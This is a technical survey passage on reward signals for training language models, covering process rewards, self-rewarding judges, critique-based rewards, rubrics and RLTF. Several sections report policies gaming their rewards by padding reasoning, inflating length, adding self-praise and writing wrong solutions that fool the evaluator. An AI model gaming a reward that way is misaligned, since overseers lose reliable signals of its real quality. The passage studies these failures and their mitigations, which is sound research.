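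If six of eight completions succeed after step 3 but only one succeeds after step 4, step 4 probably contains the mistake. This estimate can be wrong, because a strong model may recover from a mistake and a weak model may fail even when the step was correct. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that process reward models trained on labels estimated this way are worse at identifying wrong steps than language models acting as judges.

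Other methods need only labels for final answers. PRIME derives step rewards from a model trained on outcomes and updates that model as the policy changes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge that writes out its reasoning, labels each step and predicts whether the answer is right. The judge's reward depends only on that prediction, on the assumption that checking steps carefully makes the prediction more accurate. The judge had 4 billion parameters and learned from 3,200 solutions. Fan and colleagues report strong results on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, so a judge may not need step labels in training to judge steps accurately.

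### Step rewards against outcome rewards

Most of the doubts about process rewards concern training. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek tried process reward models early while developing its R1 reasoning model and abandoned them. It found that steps in general reasoning are hard to define, that their correctness is hard to judge, and that a learned reward for steps leads to reward hacking. Zhong and colleagues, citing the same project, say the benefit did not justify the computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek instead used simple rules to reward accuracy and format.

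Adding up step rewards can encourage reward hacking. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a policy that learned to write more "thinking" steps, which the reward model rated highly, instead of solving the problem. The paper proposes crediting each step with the lowest score from that step onward.

Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, for a total of 2.7. Adding five empty steps that score 0.5 each would raise the total to 5.2, but the lowest score would stay at 0.1. Using the lowest score as the reward removes the incentive to pad, although meaningless steps can still get high scores. The researchers also added rewards from checked answers, but training still collapsed after 365 training steps in a run that doubled the process rewards.

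*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reports that step-level scores were less stable than outcome scores, which makes it easier for a policy to gain reward with long but empty reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that step rewards could also keep a model from learning to correct itself partway through a solution. In the labels used by Uesato and colleagues, for example, every step after the first major mistake counted as incorrect, including any that might have repaired it.

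An experiment with a very small model seems to support process rewards. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on school maths. The model solved 63.7% of test problems when the reward was the share of steps that matched a reference solution, compared with 53.8% when only the final answer counted. Mixing in process reward with a weight of 0.1 lowered accuracy to 49.3%.

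The ten-point gain is large, but it cannot show the value of locating errors, because the software averaged the step scores into one number and GRPO gave every token in the solution the same advantage. The gain must come from partial credit for solutions that were partly right and from the extra information in the reference steps. On 45 test questions, only 22% of the process-trained model's solutions were logically valid, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained model and 56% for the untrained one, although Palandye and colleagues say that process rewards improved the validity of the reasoning.

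*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. The proof assumes that the data cover the relevant solutions well enough. In the search problem of Xu and colleagues, by contrast, the learner has to discover the right sequence, and the difference between the two kinds of feedback is exponential. Locating errors may therefore matter most on problems that a model almost never solves. It can also matter when a solution has hundreds of steps, because polynomial factors can then be large.

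For problems with checkable answers, outcome rewards are the safer default because a reliable checker is hard to exploit. Recent methods try to add step scores without losing this protection. *VeriGate* (2026) presents this as the central problem in combining process rewards with GRPO. Posterior GRPO, for example, rewards the quality of the reasoning behind a program only if the program is correct, so persuasive reasoning cannot compensate for a wrong result. Process reward models remain useful for choosing among finished solutions and guiding a search. They may help more where no program can check the result, but the correctness of a step is also harder to define there.

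### Credit for each turn

An agent's work is already divided into turns, so feedback can address each one separately. Suppose an agent has to find out when the library committee met. It lists the files, opens the minutes for March instead of May, and answers "March". A single verdict at the end would count against all three turns, although the first was fine and the third followed from the second.

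*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) introduces AgentPRM, which estimates how likely the agent is to succeed after each turn. If $s$ is everything that has happened so far and $u$ is the agent's next turn, the turn's advantage is

$$A(s,u)=Q(s,u)-V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the expected success before the turn and $Q(s,u)$ the expected success after it. If 70% of attempts succeed after the agent lists the files but only 20% after it opens the wrong minutes, the second turn has an advantage of −0.5. The final answer can lose at most another 0.2. Every token in a turn shares the same credit, so this method can identify the wrong action but not a wrong word within it.

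AgentPRM trains its reward model on complete attempts by the current agent, uses it to train a better agent, and repeats. This reward model is as open to reward hacking as the maths models. When it was trained on 10,000 attempts, the predicted reward kept rising while the agent's real success rate peaked and then fell. The researchers attribute this to too little training data. They also trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping that disagreement between them would expose the problem, but their scores all rose together.

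Written feedback can also apply to a single turn, as in the smart-home system mentioned earlier. In the library task, a comment such as "These are the March minutes; open the latest file" would identify the bad turn and how to recover while the agent could still do so. AgentPRM's −0.5 would make the same mistake less likely in future attempts, but it would not indicate which file to open.

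## What happens when a model's own judgement becomes the reward?

AgentPRM and Fine-Grained RLHF get their rewards from networks trained on labelled errors or the outcomes of many attempts. A language model can also judge answers, including its own, with little more than written instructions. This avoids most of the human labelling and has raised scores on chat benchmarks, but training then reinforces the judge's mistakes. The judge usually writes a justification too, which may make its score more accurate, but the policy learns only from the score.

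### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles, called them a constitution, and had a language model apply them in two stages.

The first stage resembles Self-Refine. A model trained only to be helpful receives a request meant to provoke a harmful answer. It answers, criticises its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it. For example, when asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model first recommends an app, then notes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and rewrites its answer to advise against it. The model made four such revisions for each of 182,831 requests. Supervised fine-tuning then taught a pretrained model to give the revised answers directly.

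When Bai and colleagues asked for revisions without critiques, small models produced more harmful text than they did with critiques, but large models did about as well either way. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers.

The second stage introduced the name "RL from AI feedback" (RLAIF). The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request. A feedback model then receives both answers and one principle as a multiple-choice question, and its probabilities for the two options give a label:

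$$p=\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A})+P(\text{B})}$$

A preference model learns to predict both these labels and 135,296 comparisons in which people judged which answer was more helpful. Reinforcement learning then maximises the preference model's score.

In one version, the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing. It usually named the better option in that reasoning, which pushed $p$ close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on such labels gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues therefore restricted $p$ to the range from 0.4 to 0.6. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 0.99 corresponds to a score difference of about 4.6, and a label of 0.6 to about 0.4. With the restriction, the written reasoning could still determine which answer was preferred, but it had little influence on the score difference.

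Human evaluators found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm. This is partly because Bai and colleagues asked these evaluators to prefer answers that explained a refusal over evasive ones, whereas the earlier labels had often rewarded evasion. With too much training, the models became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to harmful requests.

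### One round of Self-Rewarding

In Constitutional AI, the preference model stays fixed while the policy learns. Self-Rewarding makes the policy its own judge, so the judge can improve too. Each round starts with new prompts. In the main experiments, a fixed Llama 2 chat model wrote these from a few examples. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt and scores each answer out of 5 three times, with a short justification. It then learns through DPO from the answers with the highest and lowest average scores, and the resulting model starts the next round.

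The judging prompt is a rubric that gives an answer one point each for relevance, covering much of the request, usefulness, clear organisation and expert quality. Before any training as a judge, the model's rankings of answer pairs matched human rankings 65.1% of the time with this additive rubric, but only 26.6% of the time with a prompt that described five levels of quality.

Suppose the prompt asks for a summary of the library minutes, and the model gives its four answers these scores:

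| Answer | Three scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct, in three sentences | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 |
| B: correct, after a long introduction about libraries | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 |
| C: right month, but omits the vote on Sunday opening | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 |
| D: three sentences, with the meeting in March | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 |

B becomes the chosen answer and D the rejected one. When training starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both rewards in the DPO loss are 0 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)\approx0.69$. If training raises the log-probability of B by 5 and lowers D's by 5, the difference in reward is $0.1\times(5+5)=1$ at the paper's setting of $\beta=0.1$, and the loss falls to 0.31.

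This update does not use A, C or the 12 justifications, even if some of the justifications pointed out D's wrong month. It gives the long introduction in B the same credit as the correct date.

### Results with Llama 2

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023 that much stronger models have since replaced. The first of their three iterations consisted only of supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on example evaluations. The other two relied on the model's own judgements.

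| Measure | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The final win rate was higher than the 15.76% scored by one 2023 version of GPT-4. But GPT-4 was also the evaluator. Language models tend to rate longer answers more highly, and the answers more than doubled in length, so the win rates don't show how much the content improved. The researchers' own blind comparisons on 50 prompts also favoured the later models.

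The model's judging improved mainly before it began to reward itself. Supervised training on example evaluations raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two later iterations together added three percentage points. The model improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% after the first iteration to 57.7% after the third. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

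### Shared blind spots

Averaging three evaluations reduces random variation but not a mistake that the judge makes every time. A model that confuses the March meeting with the May one when it writes a summary may do so again when it judges. A summary of the wrong meeting could then receive the highest reward, and training would make the mistake more common.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) analyses a simpler reward, in which an answer scores well if it matches the model's most frequent answer. It proves that, with enough training, the probability of that answer approaches 1 whether or not it is right. A model that answers "March" 60% of the time and "May" 40% of the time would end up almost always answering "March". A written evaluation can do better if the model recognises errors that it often makes, but the reward alone does not show whether the model recognises them.

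In one experiment from *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward came from a model's answers to questions about its own solutions. Accuracy rose at first but collapsed much later in training, even as the reward kept increasing, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that led the evaluator to answer "Yes". Including the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 1% of the problems prevented the collapse. A little outside information can therefore be enough to keep self-evaluation useful, at least on problems with known answers.

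Using another model as the judge may not remove the problem if the two models are alike. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that judges can favour models similar to themselves. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of mathematical reasoning, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly at mathematics.

### Training the judge as well

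*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) addresses length and the quality of the judge together. In the library example, B won with a long introduction that added nothing. Meta-Rewarding treats answers with similar scores as equally good and chooses the shortest of them. If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest average scores, the top group contains every answer that scores at least

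$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max}+\rho\,S_{\min}$$

The number $\rho$ sets the width of the group. At $\rho=0.4$, the threshold in the example is $0.6\times4.67+0.4\times2.67=3.87$. A and B both qualify, and A becomes the chosen answer because it is shorter. The rejected answer is still D, the longest in the corresponding group at the bottom.

The same model then acts as a "meta-judge" of its own evaluations. For each prompt, the software selects the answer whose scores varied most across 11 evaluations. The meta-judge compares these evaluations in pairs, reading each pair in both orders, and explains which is more accurate. DPO then trains the model to prefer the best evaluation to the worst. Unlike the justifications in Self-Rewarding, the judge's text becomes a training target here, but the model learns only how to judge from it. The model still writes its answers without reading any evaluation.

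Over four rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-Rewarding with the same kind of length control reached 35.5%, so the meta-judge accounted for about 4 points of the gain. Average answer length hardly changed.

The evidence that the judge itself improved is weaker. On pairs that each model selected from its own scored answers, the final Meta-Rewarding and Self-Rewarding judges both agreed with GPT-4 between 64% and 65% of the time. The meta-judge also became biased towards higher scores. When two evaluations gave different scores, it preferred the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second, which was the last round to train the judge. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, leaving little room to distinguish good answers from better ones.

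### When the two answers become too similar

As a self-rewarding model improves, its worst answers improve too. Using GPT-4o-mini as an independent judge, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* that the score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank to about a ninth of its original size over four rounds with Llama-3.1-8B.

The DPO gradient shows why this matters. Let $m=\hat r(x,y_c)-\hat r(x,y_r)$ be the difference between the two rewards, and let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities that the policy gives the chosen and the rejected answer. The gradient of the loss is then

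$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\big[g_c-g_r\big]$$

The term in square brackets raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. If the answers are almost the same, the two parts nearly cancel and the model learns very little. In the library example, all four summaries might eventually give the right month and differ only in style. Small, noisy differences in the scores would then determine which summary is chosen and which is rejected.

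Temporal Self-Rewarding widens the gap between chosen and rejected answers by making the chosen ones better and the rejected ones worse. It adds the original model's answers to the candidates for the rejected answer, and one of them is usually selected because they are worse. Training on these pairs produces a temporary model, whose best answer replaces the chosen one if it scores higher. The current model then trains on the improved pairs.

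Llama-3.1-8B reached a 29.4% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 with this method, compared with 19.7% with ordinary Self-Rewarding, for a similar amount of computation. Using the old answers without the temporary model gave 29.1%, so most of the gain came from keeping bad examples available. The improvement was much smaller with Llama-3.1-70B, from 32.9% to 33.7%.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the model's own judgement with that of AutoJ, a separate judge. The 6-billion-parameter version of AutoJ worked about as well as self-judging, and the 13-billion-parameter version worked better with both methods. Self-judging therefore seems to be a convenience that a good outside judge can improve on, not a source of extra learning.

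### Right verdicts with unsound critiques

A generative reward model writes a critique of one or more answers and then gives a verdict, while the usual kind of reward model outputs only a number. Developers often train generative reward models on pairs of answers with a known human preference, and reward them for choosing the preferred answer. The critique itself is not scored, on the assumption that a model needs sound reasons to reach the right verdict.

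Wang, Wang and colleagues found in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (ICML 2026) that this assumption often fails. With two options, random guessing is right half the time. In one of their examples, a judge compares two explanations of the French Revolution and correctly prefers the first because it is better structured. But the judge also declares both factually correct, although a human critic had found historical errors in the second.

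Correct verdicts came with flawed critiques 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically as a reward model. This was very rare in mathematics, where a wrong argument rarely leads to the right number. A critique counted as flawed if it differed too much from a human critic's, so some of the critiques counted as flawed may have made valid points that the human missed.

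One remedy is to have another model check the critique, much as Meta-Rewarding does. On 49 critiques the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-5-mini was right 49% of the time when asked directly whether a critique was sound. Its accuracy rose to 86% when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique. The same change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 73% to 92%. The sample is small, but the results suggest that checking a critique is difficult without a human one for comparison.

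### Rewarding the right reasons

Wang and colleagues therefore used similarity to human critiques as part of the reward. If $S$ is the similarity between the main points of the two critiques, the judge receives

$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the format is invalid}\\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong}\\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is right and } S\le 0.5\\ 1+\lambda & \text{if the verdict is right and } S>0.5\end{cases}$$

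where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the critique. Suppose the judge compares the May and March summaries, and the human critique makes a single point, that March is the wrong month. A judge that prefers the May summary for its "better structure" earns 1, and one that mentions the wrong month earns $1+\lambda$.

The similarity $S$ is an F1 score, which combines precision, the share of the judge's points that match the human's, with recall, the share of the human's points that the judge found:

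$$S=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

If the judge mentions the month and one irrelevant point, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and $S$ is 0.67. With two irrelevant points, $S$ falls to 0.5 and the bonus disappears. Scoring by recall alone would have rewarded a judge for listing every conceivable fault, and Wang and colleagues report that this scoring tended to cause reward hacking.

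With the bonus, GRPO can discourage a lucky guess that it would otherwise reinforce. Suppose two of four critiques have the right verdict for the right reason, one has the right verdict for a bad reason (the lucky guess), and one has the wrong verdict. If only the verdict counts, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the lucky guess has an advantage of +0.25 before any division by the standard deviation. With $\lambda=1$, the rewards are 2, 2, 1 and 0, and its advantage is −0.25, so training makes that critique less likely.

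Few datasets contain human critiques, so a second network, called MetaRM, learns to predict this reward from the data that has them. It then supplies the reward for other examples and keeps learning as the judge changes. Over seven tests of judging, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained this way averaged 63.4% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for one rewarded only for its verdicts. The paper reports an overall figure of 64.8%, but that averages only six of the seven tests.

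Small judges that wrote critiques did not outperform ordinary reward models. The best ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 68.7%. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained with human critiques scored 73.0%, slightly above the 71.8% of an ordinary reward model with 70 billion parameters.

The benefit also extended to a policy that never saw a critique. Wang and colleagues trained two copies of a model with GRPO, each using scores derived from the comparisons of one of the two 7-billion-parameter judges. The copy that learned from the judge trained on human critiques won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%. Its answers were shorter, so length doesn't explain the result. Presumably, better critiques had led to better verdicts for the policy to learn from.

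In a separate test, Gemini 2.5 Pro did read the critiques and used them to rewrite answers. On HumanEval+, an extended set of programming problems, 87.2% of the rewritten programs were correct with the improved judge's critiques and 82.3% with the other judge's. Both judges criticised answers selected in the same way, so the difference probably comes from the critiques. A flawed critique can matter in either use, but the model that has to improve the answer sees the critique's wording only in the second.

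### Rubrics as rewards

Many requests have no single right answer that a program can check, but people can often list what a good answer should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write between 7 and 20 such criteria for each medical or scientific question, based on a reference answer. A judge then decides whether each criterion $c_j$ is met (1) or not (0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

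$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

For the library minutes, a rubric might require the summary to give the right month (weight 1.0), report the vote on Sunday opening (0.7), stay under four sentences (0.3) and avoid inventing decisions (0.9). The March summary fails only the first criterion, so its reward is $1.9/2.9\approx0.66$. The criteria are not verbal feedback, because someone writes them before there is an answer to evaluate. The policy receives only the final number, not the rubric or the judge's decisions.

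In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one score from 1 to 10. This version worked best overall with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy. The table shows results on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, whose scoring criteria come from physicians.

| What the judge had | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer as well | 31.7% |
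| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric improved results by about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added another 4. Much of the gain could therefore come from telling the judge what a good answer contains, whether through a list of criteria or an example. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which may favour models trained on rubrics. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation.

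Rubrics can also supplement a program that checks answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions with correct final answers.

### When a policy exploits the rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ways a rising rubric score can mislead. The judge may decide that an answer meets a criterion when it doesn't, or the rubric may leave out something important. Stronger judges greatly reduced the first problem but did not eliminate it, and they could not solve the second. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training.

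*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Noise tends to average out over many answers, but a policy can learn to increase the bias. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how software environments respond to an agent, gives the example of a policy that adds phrases praising its own output. Its designers base part of the reward on fixed rules, which such phrases cannot influence.

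*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that a policy can't rely on a simple template that satisfies all of them. This may make the rubric harder to exploit, but it can't add criteria missing from the rubric.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) addresses missing criteria more directly, though for preference reward models instead of rubrics. During training, a language model periodically reads the policy's answers, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to reward, and writes penalties for them. A judge then applies the penalties to every answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks, while adding the penalties allowed longer training and better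 final results. A written penalty could describe, for instance, the habit of opening every summary with a long introduction, but the policy would receive only a lower score and would have to discover from it what to change.

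## How can critiques during training improve answers given without critiques?

Rubrics and penalties affect a policy only by raising or lowering its score. A developer can instead show the model a critique during training and let it revise its answer, but users usually want the first answer to be good. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to use critiques during training to improve the model's first answers. They have beaten GRPO by a wide margin on logic puzzles. Their gains in maths are usually smaller, and in one comparison two of them did slightly worse than GRPO.

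### Learning to use feedback

The most direct way to train with critiques is multi-turn reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer $y_0$, receives a critique $c_0$ and writes a second answer $y_1$. An algorithm such as GRPO then maximises the total reward, $\mathbb{E}[R(x,y_0)+R(x,y_1)]$. But someone who asks a question once sees only $y_0$, so they benefit only from improvements in the first term.

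In the library example, the reward for the second summary mainly affects how the model responds to a prompt containing the minutes, the draft and the critique. The model could learn to replace "March" with "May" whenever a reader points out the mistake, and still write "March" in its first summary. Song and colleagues note that the multi-turn objective would still be well defined if meaningless text replaced the critiques, so it doesn't require the model to learn from their content.

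Learning to use feedback is enough when the same feedback will be available later. *RLEF* (2024), from a team at Meta, trains models to write programs over several attempts. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), software runs each program on public tests and returns the results, and the model revises its program until it passes or reaches a limit. The reward is 1 if the final program also passes a set of held-out tests. A programmer's computer can also run tests, so the model can use the same process after training.

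Human comments are harder to get after training, so Song and colleagues designed RLTF for critiques that are available only during training. Its two versions, self-distillation and feedback modelling, each add a training signal to ordinary reinforcement learning on both answers.

### Learning from the second answer

RLTF's self-distillation treats the second answer as if the model had written it without the critique. The revision prompt tells the model to write a fresh solution that doesn't mention the critique or the earlier attempt. Otherwise the model might learn to begin its first answers with phrases like "Correctly applying the critique".

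The second answers come from a different distribution than first answers do. As in the derivation of ILF, an importance weight can correct for this. Here it is the probability of the second answer without the critique, divided by its probability with it:

$$w(y_1)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x,y_0,c_0)}$$

Suppose the model writes "May" with probability 0.2 without the critique and 0.95 with it. A second summary that says "May" has a weight of 0.2/0.95 ≈ 0.21, and one that says "March" has a weight of 0.8/0.05 = 16. The weighted average reward is 0.95 × (0.2/0.95) = 0.2, the success rate of first attempts. The weights make the update correct on average, but a rare failure counts 76 times as much as a success.

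This imbalance grows with length, because an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios. On problems from AIME 2024, the log-probabilities of an answer under the two conditions differed by an average of 142. A difference of 142 makes one probability about $10^{62}$ times the other. Song and colleagues clipped the weights in two ways, but training remained unstable.

They therefore drop the weights and use the gradient

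$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_0,c_0)}\big[A(y_1)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\big]$$

Without the weights, the update is no longer the exact gradient of the first answer's expected reward. For the single choice between "May" and "March", with a baseline of 0.2, the expected gradient with respect to the log-odds of "May" is 0.16 with the weights and 0.61 without them. Dropping the weights therefore makes the step larger in this case but keeps its direction. The direction is not guaranteed to stay the same for longer answers, though the unweighted version worked best in the experiments.

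### A baseline that does not cancel the signal

The advantage $A(y_1)$ also needs a baseline. GRPO would normally use the mean reward of the second answers in the group. But if the critiques work well, nearly all the second answers are correct, so subtracting their mean leaves almost no training signal.

If each of $N$ second answers succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that they all receive the same reward is

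$$p^N+(1-p)^N$$

Song and colleagues used groups of eight. If each revision has a 90% chance of success, the probability that all eight succeed or all eight fail is $0.9^8+0.1^8\approx0.43$, so about 43% of groups give no update. At a 99% success rate, about 92% give no update. As the revisions become more reliable, the model learns less from them, even if its first answers are still poor.

RLTF instead subtracts the mean reward of the first answers:

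$$A(y_1^i)=R(x,y_1^i)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}R(x,y_0^j)$$

If two of eight first summaries have the right month and all eight second summaries do, each second summary has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The advantage of a correct revision shrinks only as the first answers improve. If none of the first answers is correct, the baseline is 0, so failed revisions don't affect this part of the update, and it works like ILF.

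Comparing each second answer with its own first answer would also avoid the collapse. However, a correct second answer would then get an advantage of 0 whenever its first answer was also correct, even if most other first answers were wrong, and the estimate would usually be noisier. In the experiments, the group's mean reward on first answers worked better as a baseline than its mean reward on second answers. Song and colleagues prove that their baseline introduces no bias, but the proof relies on importance weights that the final method omits.

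### Predicting the critique

The other version of RLTF, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the critique. The training objective subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the prediction loss from the multi-turn reward:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y_0)+R(x,y_1)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(c_0\mid x,y_0)\big]$$

The prediction loss treats $y_0$ as fixed, so the model can't lower the loss by writing answers that are easier to criticise. Critique Fine-Tuning uses a similar loss but trains on a fixed collection of answers and uses no reward.

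Predicting critiques could improve first answers because it gives the model something to learn from every failure. Song and colleagues show that if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of attempts succeeds, a model needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ attempts to estimate even one component of the reward gradient reliably. The model they trained, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, solved about 0.1% of the Binary Matrix puzzles before training, which implies roughly 1,000 attempts. But each failed attempt receives a critique of up to 200 words, which the model can learn to predict.

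Their theoretical analysis covers an idealised early stage of training, when all attempts still come from the original model. It shows that predicting critiques can change the model's internal representations in directions that the reward barely affects, but it does not prove that these changes improve the answers.

A model trained this way can also criticise its own answers after training. Song and colleagues let it revise its answers up to five times using its own critiques. It improved more over these revisions than a model trained only on rewards, even when those included rewards for writing useful critiques. Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds.

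### Results on puzzles and maths

The table shows accuracy in per cent. Where an arrow joins two numbers, the first is for answers written without a critique and the second is for answers written after one. DAPO and DeepMath are collections of training problems.

| Test | GRPO, one answer | GRPO, two answers | RLTF, self-distillation | RLTF, feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 37.3 | 35.2 → 63.6 | 80.2 → 89.6 | 88.0 → 91.0 |
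| Shortest Path | 38.5 | 38.4 → 83.6 | 83.0 → 89.2 | 90.5 → 97.6 |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5 | 95.0 → 97.8 | 97.6 → 98.9 | 97.8 → 99.3 |
| MATH500, after DAPO | 52.6 | 52.3 → 69.2 | 54.8 → 72.5 | 56.7 → 77.1 |
| MATH500, after DeepMath | 55.8 | 57.8 → 74.1 | 59.8 → 76.5 | 63.6 → 79.3 |
| AIME 2024, after DAPO | 5.8 | 2.5 → 14.2 | 8.8 → 18.5 | 8.3 → 25.0 |

On the Knights and Knaves and Shortest Path puzzles, multi-turn training with two-answer GRPO made the model much better at using critiques, but its first answers were no better than with one-answer GRPO. Both versions of RLTF more than doubled first-answer accuracy on these puzzles.

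Binary Matrix, where the task is to find the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero, is an exception. Two-answer GRPO reached 95.0% on first answers, compared with 12.5% for one-answer GRPO, which left RLTF little room to improve. One possible explanation, which Song and colleagues don't test, is that critiques led to the earliest correct solutions, and the model then used the same method in its first answers because one procedure solves every grid.

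RLTF raised first-answer accuracy on the maths benchmark MATH500 by only 2 to 8 points over one-answer GRPO. Song and colleagues attribute the smaller gain than on puzzles to training problems that resemble the test less closely. The same generator produced the training and test puzzles, while the maths problems came from different collections.

The model seems to have absorbed only part of what critiques could teach it about maths, because critiques still improved its answers after training. Before training, a critique raised Llama's accuracy on MATH500 from 37.6% to 58.3%, a gain of 20.7 points. After training on DAPO, a critique added 17.7 points with self-distillation and 20.4 with feedback modelling. On Knights and Knaves, a critique added only 9.4 and 3.0 points respectively after training.

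### What the critic was shown

The critic in these experiments was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, about 29 times as many as Llama. Its instructions for maths and logic problems, printed in the paper's appendix, include the problem and the model's solution but no reference answer. The critic has to write a step-by-step analysis, then a critique with concrete hints and a verdict. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the critic had the correct answers.

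However, a strong critic can often solve the problem itself and pass the solution on. In one Shortest Path example, Llama wrongly concluded that no route existed. The critique listed every cell on a valid route, and Llama only had to convert the cells into directions. Another critique corrected a sum in a maths problem by giving the right total.

Part of RLTF's gain could therefore come from copying a stronger model's solutions. One-answer GRPO had no access to that model, and two-answer GRPO had the critiques but no direct way to apply them to first answers. Training Llama on the large model's own solutions to the same problems would be a useful further comparison.

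Correct second answers can also contain poor reasoning. In a published Knights and Knaves example, the critique recommends testing assumptions, and the second attempt reaches the right answer. The attempt includes a plan to test for contradictions, but no test follows, only a statement of who tells the truth. A reward based on the final answer would train the model to write more text like this.

### SDPO

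RLTF's self-distillation has the model write a second answer, while SDPO, the method in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, has the model reassess each token of its first answer using the feedback. SDPO uses the same model as a "student", which receives only the question $x$, and a "teacher", which also receives the feedback $f$.

After the student writes an answer $y$, the software gives the same answer to the teacher and records the probabilities that the teacher would have assigned at each position. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by minimising

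$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}}(\theta)=\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\Big)$$

The bar over the teacher's $\pi_\theta$ means that training treats its probabilities as constants. Without this, training could lower the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback and match the student. In practice, the method uses a symmetric version of the divergence because it makes training more stable.

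The gradient of this loss has the form of a policy gradient in which each possible next token $v$ has its own advantage:

$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

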